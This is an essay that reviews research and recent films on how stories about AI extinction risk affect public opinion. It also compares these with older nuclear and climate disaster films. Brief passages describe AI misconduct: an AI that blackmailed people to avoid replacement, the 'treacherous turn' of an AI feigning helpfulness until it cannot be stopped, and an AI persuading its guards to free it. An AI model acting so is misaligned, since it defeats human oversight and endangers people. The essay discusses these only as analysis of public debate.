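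Participants first described their circumstances. The system then wrote the opening of a story about them, and they continued it for six or seven minutes while the AI suggested phrases. In the version on science funding, the participant needed to see a specialist but faced a 14-month wait because of cuts to medical training. In the other version, an attack on satellites disrupted everyday life. The researchers randomly assigned other people to read a story by an expert on the same subject, or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The first experiment had 1,007 participants and the second had 894.

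The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the experts' stories did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Their effect on opinions was much less consistent. Support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher after the personal story than after the expert's story, but support for science funding was only 0.16 higher. Support for science funding differed by 0.10 between the personal-story group and people who had written about something unrelated, which could be due to chance.

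Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In that experiment, the story shifted the opinions of people who knew little about the subject and barely affected the rest. Similarly, newcomers in Nate Soares's audience at Harvard changed their views most. If this explanation is right, an AI film released now may change fewer minds than it would have in 2020, because so many people have heard about the risk of extinction from AI since Coxon's resignation.

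Participants made complaints that people who write about AI catastrophe will recognize. One found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science funding experiment, the 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the story working and for it failing. A specific detail helps readers imagine a risk, but also gives them something to reject. Others said they became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. A film about one family's escape from a rogue AI could easily distract viewers from policy in the same way.

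### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics complain that both talk of killer robots and serious warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of an AI doomsday was crowding out serious discussion of existing risks. *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and a Washington Post article from the following week, which quoted critics who thought that people worried about extinction were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others.

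Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ between topics.

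If extinction stories distract people, those who saw the extinction headlines should rate immediate harms lower than people who saw no headlines. The table shows the difference between those two groups:

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
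| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction raised concern about extinction by about a quarter of a point out of five. They generally didn't lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it, perhaps because frightening news about AI makes people more suspicious of AI in general.

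The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which the critics would have predicted. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing. They ran the third experiment partly to check earlier results, and this one did not hold up. The third experiment's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small effect is still possible. But these numbers give little support to the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias.

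In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected the two kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened, which is surprising because one of them is the end of humanity. Perhaps people choose the top of a ten-point scale for anything very bad.

The headline format limits how far the result applies to films. Participants read five short items once and answered straight away. A two-hour film might absorb them more, and years of films might have an effect that a few minutes of reading can't. Films full of robots might also be more likely than headlines about extinction to give people the wrong idea of what AI is, so that they don't recognise a biased algorithm as AI.

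A more basic problem is that participants rating dangers on a scale don't have to choose between them. They can give every danger nine out of ten, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time for debate. Critics often worry about this kind of competition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point in its review, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against a simple distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes is more careful than the title of her article with Gilardi, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

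The argument has to establish more when it is about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version, in which talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and so draws attention away from current harms. This requires that investment has risen, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that more investment leads people to neglect present harms. The paper finds the second claim doubtful because ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. That success could have attracted the investors and alarmed the researchers at the same time.

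That reply weakens only one version of the argument. Someone could test the institutional claim by measuring how much parliamentary time, grant money or news coverage went to bias and surveillance before and after a burst of publicity about extinction. They could start with the weeks after Coxon's post, though so much else was happening in AI that the effect would be hard to isolate.

Some people who want more public pressure on AI companies have almost the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction doesn't hold attention long enough to distract anyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs,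 relationships and mental health. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding out what works but also a stake in the answer. They wrote ten months before Coxon's post, and how long public attention lasts after it will test their argument better than the number of views.

### Which effects did the researchers measure?

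Most of these researchers measured concern about AI or support for it. The table sorts their studies by five effects a film might have, and a dash means the study has no result for that effect. The attention column is empty because the researchers chose what participants watched or read. The expert opinion column is empty because nobody asked participants what they thought AI researchers believe.

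| Study | Attention | Knowledge of the arguments | Concern | Picture of expert opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nader and colleagues | – | – | Belief in an AI takeover | – | – |
| Brewer and colleagues | – | – | Support for AI | – | – |
| Carpenter and Young in Good Authority | – | – | Opposition to autonomous weapons | – | – |
| Bingaman and colleagues | – | – | Support for AI | – | – |
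| Appel and colleagues | – | Only how well people felt they understood robots | – | – | Willingness to use a robot |
| Jones and Paris | – | – | – | – | Willingness to justify radical acts |
| Hou and colleagues | – | Only a quiz on the articles | Views of AI's effects and safety | – | – |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | – | – | Closeness of risks unrelated to AI | – | Voting intentions on satellite security |
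| Hoes and Gilardi | – | – | Existential and immediate harms | – | – |

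## How do recent documentaries and dramas present the disagreement?

None of those experiments used a film in which AI experts disagree, but three recent films are about that disagreement. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is a documentary with more than 40 interviewees. *Writing Doom* (2024) is a 27-minute film in which television writers argue about whether a superintelligence would make a good villain. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* (2026) is a drama about the struggle for control of OpenAI.

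### The AI Doc: more than 40 people in 104 minutes

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar in 2023 for *Navalny*, about the Russian opposition leader, directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell. Roher's wife was pregnant with their first child while he was making the film, so he asks one expert after another whether this is a terrible time to become a parent.

Campaigners helped to start *The AI Doc*. Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry. He told Shapira that after ChatGPT appeared, people inside AI companies called to ask for help raising awareness. Harris and his colleagues then suggested a film to friends who had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Harris also appears in the documentary as one of its leading pessimists, and he told Shapira that the chance of a bad future is above 50% unless the world changes course.

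Getting the other side on camera took longer. The Canadian Press' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026) reports that the producer Ted Tremper sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and got six replies. According to Silverstein's *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (2026), the team eventually held preliminary interviews with about 140 people and filmed more than 40. If 40 people shared the running time equally, each would get less than 2.6 minutes, because the film also includes animations and Roher's family.

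Reviewers describe roughly this order:

| Part of the film | Some of the people in it | What Roher hears |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Harris, his colleague Aza Raskin, Eliezer Yudkowsky | A superintelligent AI would have no use for people, and extinction would follow |
| Optimism | Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Guillaume Verdon, who founded an AI start-up | AI will transform medicine and help to end poverty, so there has never been a better time to have a child |
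| A search for middle ground | Karen Hao, a journalist; Daniel Kokotajlo, a whistleblower | AI products reflect the companies that make them, and those companies are racing one another |
| Company heads | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic | They are building it anyway, and Altman says he isn't scared |

The pessimists get some memorable lines. When Roher asks Yudkowsky about the collapse of humanity, Yudkowsky corrects him to "abrupt extermination". Harris says he knows people working on AI risk who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". Neither line explains why things might get that bad, though the film does offer some reasons, including the case of an AI system that resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement. But Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, a review for The Verge, complains that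 when Roher asks whether an apocalypse is coming, the pessimists often answer with little more than "maybe" or "probably". When one of them predicts a robot uprising, the film cuts to clips from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

Screen Daily's reviewer thought that the optimists in *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) explain even less and that their case mostly assumes people will use AI for the greater good.

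This is a poor reply to Yudkowsky, who doubts that anyone will be able to control a superintelligence, however good their intentions. An optimist can be right about everything a controlled AI could do for medicine without addressing whether it can be controlled. Yann LeCun did address that question before the Toronto debate, when he argued for building and testing systems gradually. From the reviewers' accounts, the first half of *The AI Doc* sounds more like two forecasts in a row than an argument and a reply.

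The two camps also agree that AI will soon transform the world, which many researchers dispute. Pulliam-Moore writes that the first two parts treat AI as "almost magical", and that only the third explains how language models find patterns in huge amounts of data. For the first hour or so, viewers hear nothing that supports Melanie Mitchell's view that superhuman AI is too distant to worry about. Giving doom and utopia similar amounts of time could therefore create a false balance, even if neither side feels unfairly treated.

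Roher ends up in between. "Apocaloptimist" is his word for someone who rejects both labels, and he told the Associated Press that he believes "it is both at the same time". This reasonably describes the possibilities, since the same technology could turn out very well or very badly, but it doesn't indicate how likely either outcome is. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 60% could both call themselves apocaloptimists, though they would presumably want very different laws.

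### Balance or a lack of questions?

Admirers of the film like that it doesn't take a side. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) concedes that this approach can look noncommittal, but defends it as reflecting real uncertainty. Common Sense Media's *The AI Doc*, a review for parents, calls the film more a personal essay than a definitive account and says Roher was wise to deliver the bad news first.

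Screen Daily's reviewer objects that Roher accepts whatever he hears. The pessimists frighten him, then the optimists reassure him, and he challenges neither group, although he asked Alexei Navalny some tough questions in his previous film. Pulliam-Moore makes the same complaint about the interviews with Altman and Amodei, and thinks the film ends up being hype for both camps.

I think the critics have the stronger case. Experts are uncertain, so a film that declared a winner would mislead people. But an interviewer can stay neutral and still ask Verdon what happens if the system doesn't do what its owners want, or ask Yudkowsky what evidence would change his mind. Viewers would then know what the two disagree about, whereas a change of mood between interviews shows only that they disagree.

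The choice of experts matters as much as the questions. Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?* compares Roher's *The AI Doc* with Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, another documentary at the 2026 Sundance festival. Veatch relies on philosophers, cultural critics and historians instead of technologists, and traces the idea of artificial intelligence back to eugenics. Viewers of Roher's film might conclude that experts disagree about whether AI will save or destroy humanity, while viewers of Veatch's might conclude that this is the wrong thing to argue about. Neither director set out to show how common each view is, and their selections of experts could not show it.

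### Who saw it, and what happens next

*The AI Doc* opened in 786 US cinemas on 27 March 2026. It took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in total, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). If tickets cost about $12, the average cinema sold about 23 a day over the opening weekend, and roughly 106,000 people paid to see the film in total. That is a tiny audience compared with the 110 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

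The home release followed on 14 April. By 15 September, a week after Coxon's post, the film was on Netflix and other large platforms. Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, a figure for access rather than viewing. Still, streaming could easily matter more than the cinema run did. Shapira puts the audience of *The Social Dilemma*, an earlier Netflix documentary featuring Harris, at 100 million.

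The film ends with the question of what people will do about AI, and Harris's organisation suggests several actions. Its announcement asks viewers to share the film with five people and host a screening. Its web page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, seven principles for new laws and product standards, and a link to join a campaign called the Human Movement. Harris explained the strategy in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). He said companies and countries race because each is afraid of losing to the others, and he expects that to change once they are more afraid of everybody losing.

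Harris wants *The AI Doc* to inform people, worry them and get them to act, and he seems to expect that informing them will lead to the rest. He told the Associated Press that if 99% of people understood the basics, they would say, "That doesn't sound good." But the experts in the film understand the basics far better than most viewers, and they disagree. A viewer could learn a lot from the film and reasonably end up less worried.

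The makers' evidence that the film works is anecdotal. Tremper says that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, watched it and understood it. In Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human*, a writer who had been trying to ignore AI describes being riveted. She explains clearly why competition might lead companies to neglect safety, but says of superintelligence only that nobody is sure what it might do on its own. Bui, who was already sceptical of AI, expects neither documentary to change other sceptics' minds much.

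The film's structure would make its effect on viewers unusually easy to test. Researchers could re-edit it so that the optimists come first, randomly assign viewers to either version, and ask everyone how worried they are, what the best argument on each side is, and how many AI researchers hold each view. If the answers depended on who spoke last, much of the film's persuasive effect would come from Roher's move from dread to hope.

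### Writing Doom: putting the argument in the script

*Writing Doom* is set in one room, with about six people and no special effects. A television network has told the writers of a political thriller to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of the next season. Max, a newcomer and machine learning PhD student, has to explain to his colleagues why this is harder than it sounds.

Suzy Shepherd, who wrote and directed *Writing Doom*, said in Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024) that watching clever people follow the arguments and fail to find a way out had made her afraid of AI, while no big action scene ever had. She rewatched *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury argues in a single room, and set out to do something similar.

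Max's first example is a chess program told to make its chance of winning as high as possible. If it were clever enough, it might take over the world's computers and electricity to study more chess, and millions of people would starve when the power failed. This is the same reasoning as in the case of the AI that looks for antibiotics. The other writers then raise objections that many viewers will have thought of already. A transcript of *Writing Doom* includes these exchanges:

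| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A machine can't want anything. | Genes don't have wishes either, but they affect the world as if they wanted to survive. |
| If it's so clever, it will know what we meant. | People know that sex evolved to produce babies, and they invented condoms anyway. |
| Then tell it to follow our values. | Developers can only reward good behaviour in training. They can't tell whether it will last. |
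| Turn it off when it does something suspicious. | It could be helpful until it was too powerful to stop. |
| Keep it underground with no internet. | If Neanderthals locked up Einstein, he would eventually talk one of them into letting him out. |

Researchers call the fourth reply the "treacherous turn". Max explains it with the example of a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. Every candidate is cleverer than the child and knows the child is watching, so a thief will behave just as well as an honest manager. The child may even prefer the thief, because an honest adult would forbid ice cream for dinner. The example illustrates how training an AI on human approval could reward the wrong system, which none of the six Hollywood films compared earlier explains.

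This speech nearly didn't make it into the film. Shepherd showed her first draft to an AI safety researcher, who approved it. A week before shooting, she showed it to another, who said it was interesting but not worrying without the treacherous turn. The second researcher also questioned lines the first had praised, including one Shepherd had copied from the Future of Life Institute's website. She discovered that even people who share a fear of AI disagree about how to explain it.

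Writing the objections also showed her what she didn't know. She had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* years before and thought she understood the subject. Then one of her characters suggested turning the machine off, and she wondered whether that might work. Whenever she had a doubt like this, she gave it to a character and read until she could write the next line. *The AI Doc* might have been a better film if Roher had used the same method on his interviewees.

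### An argument with one expert

The sceptics in *Writing Doom* are all amateurs, and Max answers nearly everything they say. One colleague takes a position close to LeCun's and asks why people couldn't keep trying different systems until one works. Max replies that nobody could be sure a system was safe, and that there is basically one chance to get it right, because people will build AI into every part of their lives. LeCun would have asked why it should be all or nothing, when engineers can start with weaker systems and learn from their mistakes, but nobody in the room knows enough to press the point.

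An interviewer asked Shepherd about adding a second machine-learning expert to *Writing Doom*, one who wasn't worried. Shepherd could see the dramatic possibilities, but said that space was limited, that plenty of people were already telling the public not to worry, and that she would have been tempted to include arguments she thought weak just for balance. Her impression was that quite a few machine-learning researchers are afraid, though maybe not a majority. Viewers can't learn this from the film, because its only expert is afraid.

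Max isn't certain, though. Shepherd had him admit that the arguments are fuzzy because a reviewer insisted on it. Max also says that some of the best counterarguments suggest researchers have misunderstood how an AI gets its goals, and that they know very little about what goes on inside today's systems.

Shepherd said she could have made an equally good film in which AI risk was unimportant, so a story with a message felt a little like propaganda even when she believed the message. That other film would probably not have won the contest she entered, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked entrants to explain what superintelligence is and to answer the question "how might it threaten humanity?" Its judges chose *Writing Doom* from more than 180 entries for the $20,000 grand prize.

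The film has since had more than 500,000 views on YouTube, about five times the estimated cinema audience of *The AI Doc*, though YouTube's figure includes people who stopped watching before the end. Shepherd doesn't know what effect it had on viewers. In *Seat at the Table*, a post about her next film, she writes that effects are always hard to gauge and asks people to show the film to friends and report back. She now thinks that stories about AI, including her own, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people from acting, and she wants to make preventing a disaster look exciting.

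### Artificial: turning positions into people

*Artificial* dramatises the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned as chief executive within days. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, reportedly played a key part in removing him.

The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) describes how screenwriter Simon Rich builds the story around Sutskever (Yura Borisov), who dreams of computers that think for themselves. Geoffrey Hinton (Mark Rylance), his professor and later his boss at Google, insists that somebody must first make sure such power is safe. Altman (Andrew Garfield) recruits Sutskever to a start-up with high ideals, then pushes it to grow at their expense. Sutskever has to choose between Hinton's caution and Altman's speed.

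A company drama can show why sensible people would build something they fear, which killer-robot films rarely do. Sutskever is ambitious as well as worried, he owes his position to Altman, and resisting could wreck the company. Drama works well for this kind of danger partly because actors can portray such pressure much more easily than a film can show an AI's training going wrong.

The boardroom fight at OpenAI is a poor way to present the technical argument. The A.V. Club's critic writes that the science "plays second fiddle to the human drama" and compares Sam Altman to a Bond villain. If somebody more scrupulous ran OpenAI, its researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem and its rivals would still be racing, but a viewer might leave thinking that the trouble with AI is Altman. A manipulative chief executive also wouldn't be evidence that his product could kill everyone.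 A boardroom fight encourages viewers to decide which character they trust and then accept that character's forecast.

The plot also assumes the technology is powerful. In the official description, given in ABC Audio's *Andrew Garfield is Sam Altman in 'Artificial' official trailer* (2026), Hinton makes a breakthrough certain to "alter humanity forever", and a battle follows over who should control it. That leaves little room for a researcher who thinks the breakthrough is overrated. In the trailer, Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive, is alarmed that ChatGPT spreads misinformation and can manipulate people, which are present harms rather than threats to humanity's survival.

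Audiences can compare the drama's Altman with the real one, who tells Roher in *The AI Doc* that he isn't scared and that he is expecting a baby in March. Screen Daily's reviewer found him measured and more nuanced than the film's other advocates of AI. Altman had every reason to be, because Roher wanted reassurance and asked him gentle questions. The impression Altman makes has little bearing on whether AI is safe, whether he presents himself in the documentary or Rich portrays him in the drama.

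### Why Amazon let it go, and when it opens

Amazon was going to distribute *Artificial* but dropped it in June 2026, when the film was nearly finished. In its statement, Amazon said only that a different studio would serve the film better. TheWrap's *Neon Wishes ChatGPT a Happy Birthday Ahead of 'Artificial' Release* (2026) notes that Amazon had signed a $50 billion partnership with OpenAI in February, and many people online assumed the two decisions were connected.

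That may be right, but nobody has confirmed it. Bleeding Cool's *Artificial* (2026) mentions reports that Amazon disliked the portrayal of Altman and Elon Musk, and others that the film did badly with test audiences. It adds that Guadagnino's films aren't expected to test well anyway. The timing fits the first explanation, but Amazon might have dropped the film that same month because of poor test results. Neon, an independent distributor, took over in July.

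*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026. It opens in a few US cinemas on 25 December and more widely on 8 January 2027. Eastern Eye gives 22 January 2027, which is the UK and Ireland date according to *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date* (Hibbs, 2026). Bleeding Cool's "January 2028" appears to be an error, since the same article puts the 2026 festival screenings in 2025. Until the film opens, most of what people know about it comes from trailers and from critics who saw it at festivals.

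### Is doom good advertising?

Pulliam-Moore's harshest criticism of *The AI Doc* is that the pessimists' warnings are a form of advertising for AI companies. A similar argument appeared in two articles a month after Coxon's resignation.

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, sets out the commercial version in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He notes that AI is extremely expensive and its business model is unproven. The investment pays off only if people use AI for almost everything, which they will do only if they think it is extraordinarily good. Warnings that AI could end civilisation make it sound as powerful as any technology could be, and so easily capable of everyday tasks such as handling email. Serazio doesn't accuse Coxon of lying, but he thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

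Philip Ball's objection is more about authority. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists then assume the people building AI know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wants people to challenge the framing rather than the percentages, and cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about who is treated as an expert.

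Coxon had already denied the charge in his post, writing that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Someone running a marketing stunt would say the same, so his resignation is better evidence, as is Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. People who give up a job at a company to criticise it are unlikely to be trying to sell its products. This doesn't refute Serazio, who is talking about the effect of the warnings and not the motive.

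Serazio's own research raises a harder problem for his argument. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. Companies paid for advertisements in which AI organises a book club or helps a child to write a fan letter, which suggests that they don't expect talk of extinction to attract customers. Serazio could reply that the warnings impress investors while the commercials reassure everyone else. He would then need evidence that the warnings, and not just ChatGPT's success, drew investors.

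The experiments on readers support only half of the sales-pitch theory. Frightening headlines made AI seem more capable of harm, as Serazio would predict, but frightening articles also lowered readers' opinion of AI. Neither team asked whether people would pay for a chatbot or buy shares in OpenAI, though both questions would be easy to add.

Ball's argument about expertise is stronger. Knowing how to build a language model doesn't qualify someone to predict what governments and companies will do with it, and Grace and colleagues gave a similar warning about the forecasting skills of the researchers they surveyed. But Ball's claim that the industry imposed the extinction story is hard to reconcile with his own examples of people who told it earlier, the philosopher Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Yoshua Bengio, who made the case in Toronto, founded an academic research institute.

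Both writers also leave open whether AI could escape human control, the question that matters most to a worried viewer. Serazio says outright that a warning can be an advertisement and still be true. A viewer who wants to judge the risk has to look at the reasons, such as Max's story of the five-year-old and LeCun's answer about gradual testing, and not at who profits from the fear.

The three films fit the advertising theory to different degrees. It fits the first half of *The AI Doc* best, where pessimists and optimists alike describe a technology of almost unlimited power and Roher believes them all, although the campaign around the film asks for laws that AI companies might not welcome. It fits *Writing Doom* less well, since a freelance film editor made it with her own money, hoping to win a prize. Amazon had a large stake in OpenAI's success but gave up *Artificial*, which makes OpenAI's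 technology look powerful enough to change the fate of humanity. That would be a strange decision if fear sold AI as well as Serazio thinks, unless the film's portrait of Altman hurt OpenAI more than the fear helped it.

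## What have earlier disaster films done to opinion and policy?

*The AI Doc*, *Writing Doom* and *Artificial* are too recent for anyone to know how they will affect public opinion. Some older films about nuclear war and climate change had far larger audiences, which researchers surveyed at the time.

### The Day After: more dread, the same politics

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on the ABC television network on 20 November 1983. The made-for-television film follows a doctor, a farming family and their neighbours through a nuclear attack that destroys Kansas City and the radiation sickness afterwards. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how both sides of the argument over nuclear weapons expected the film to change minds. Supporters of a "freeze", a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, got hold of early copies and organised viewing parties.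 A conservative publisher predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Hotlines were set up for distraught viewers, but few people called.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening ABC broadcast the nuclear war film *The Day After*, both before and after it aired. The film did not transform their views of nuclear war or the arms build-up. The one surprising change helped President Reagan, although its director had boasted that ABC was paying to "call Ronald Reagan a liar" about whether people could survive a nuclear war.

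Overpeck's account suggests a possible reason. Straight after the film, ABC interviewed George Shultz, the secretary of state, who said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had been based on this view for decades. A frightened viewer could accept everything in the film and still think that Reagan's weapons were the best way to prevent a nuclear war.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war more on their minds, thought they were less likely to survive one, had less wish to survive it and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

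The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one mainly tested opinions on policy and the other mainly dread and intentions. They also started at different times. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found were in people who hadn't seen the film, so the weeks of controversy probably affected people too. Crossen and colleagues made their first calls after most of that controversy, so they would have missed any change it had already caused.

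But a longer gap between surveys also leaves more time for other events to affect the answers. According to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis, the astronomer Carl Sagan was then campaigning to warn Americans about "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests.

Support for a nuclear freeze also had little room to grow, because polls showed that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans already wanted one. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would comply, and *The Day After* did not address that doubt because it was about the effects of a nuclear attack.

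### The Day After Tomorrow: more worried, less convinced

In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic current, a giant wave floods Manhattan, and a new ice age begins almost at once. Leiserowitz used the film as a natural experiment, as he explains in a piece also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*. He surveyed Americans a week before the film opened and again three weeks after. The second survey included extra viewers so that he could compare them with people who hadn't seen it, according to the abstract of his article *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004).

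Viewers were more worried about climate change, more supportive of policies against it and more willing to change their own behaviour, even after Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences. He concludes that a film can have "social impact at scale". But the film probably had only a small effect on the country as a whole. About 10% of Americans saw it, and 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Even if the film caused that entire 11-point gap, it raised concern across the population by only about one point, which most polls couldn't detect.

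The film may not have caused the whole gap, because people who already cared about the climate had more reason to see it. Two European teams avoided this problem by questioning the same cinema-goers before and after the film. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed 301 people in Norwich, England. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, surveyed 1,118 in six German cities.

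| | United States | Norwich | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Viewers with non-viewers | The same viewers, before and after | The same viewers, before and after |
| Worry | 83% of viewers concerned, against 72% of non-viewers | Average concern rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | No change in fear |
| Belief that climate change will happen | Viewers more convinced that it is real | Expectation of experiencing it fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 | Share calling it "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% |

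The rise in concern in Norwich was small. About 61% of people gave the same answer both times, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less so. Respondents also grew more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film is not about, so some of the effect may have been general unease.

The fall in belief that climate change would happen is more surprising, because the film was meant to warn people about it, though most of the Germans who changed their minds moved only from "very probable" to "rather probable". Reusswig and colleagues think the film confused people, who expected slow warming, saw a sudden ice age, and transferred their doubts about the ice age to climate change in general. Only about 10% dismissed the film as pure fiction. Most thought it exaggerated something true, but had no easy way to tell which parts were exaggerated. One viewer in Norwich complained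 that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

This may be consistent with the American result. About 91% of the German audience already thought climate change was at least rather probable, so belief had much more room to fall than to rise. If the Americans who chose to see the film were already more convinced than other people, Leiserowitz's comparison could also have hidden a similar fall.

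Neither European study had a comparison group that didn't see the film. But other news is unlikely to have caused the drop in belief, because people filled in both questionnaires on the same visit to the cinema.

### Did viewers learn the wrong science?

Only 10% of German viewers said they had learned nothing new. When Reusswig and colleagues asked what they had learned, 19% of the answers mentioned the role of ocean currents and 15% mentioned rapid cooling or an ice age.

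The first lesson is sound, since ocean currents do affect the climate, and Reusswig and colleagues say that scientists can't rule out a shutdown in the North Atlantic. The second is mostly wrong. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *What's After The Day After Tomorrow?* explains that researchers were studying regional cooling around the North Atlantic that might take a decade, not a global ice age.

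American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could cause either. In Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*, Leiserowitz says viewers "did learn some important new ideas". They did, but belief in the ice age also counts as a success in a survey that measures only whether people learned something.

### How long the effects lasted

Lowe and colleagues invited viewers back a month later, and 11 came. Several said their sense of urgency had faded as they went back to everyday life, though one was still recycling more. Reusswig and colleagues reached 101 of their viewers by telephone after about four weeks. Of these, 48 had called climate change very probable before the film, 30 did straight afterwards, and 33 did a month later. Both groups were small, but the results suggest that the doubt a film raises may last longer than the motivation to act.

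Leiserowitz planned a third survey four months after the film to look for lasting effects, but his summary gives no results from it. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact*, a more recent study, found that watching a climate-themed episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary* increased support for action on climate change. The effects shrank over time but often lasted at least seven to ten days.

The film's clearest success was getting attention. *The Long Melt* (2015) cites Leiserowitz's finding that the film generated more than ten times as much news coverage as a major United Nations climate report in 2001. Leiserowitz also describes a study that found traffic to climate websites rose from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their websites on the day of the release and missed the first ten days of this period.

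The evidence on *Don't Look Up* (2021), a satire in which politicians and the media ignore scientists' warnings about an approaching comet, is weaker. Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, surveyed 2,045 Americans a few months after it came out. Viewers who were deeply absorbed in the film had greener attitudes, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. But the film was probably more absorbing to people who already agreed with scientists, so the attitudes may have come first.

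In *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, Marshall and Lu report that watching the film made Republicans 15% less supportive of immediate government action on climate and independents 9% more supportive, with almost no change among Democrats. They don't explain in their short summary how they separated the film's effect from people's existing views. The two results could both be right if few Republicans were absorbed in the film and the rest were annoyed by it.

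### What The Day After did to Reagan

A film that barely changes public opinion could still affect policy by influencing a president. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) discusses Craig's book on the subject, which is subtitled *How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*.

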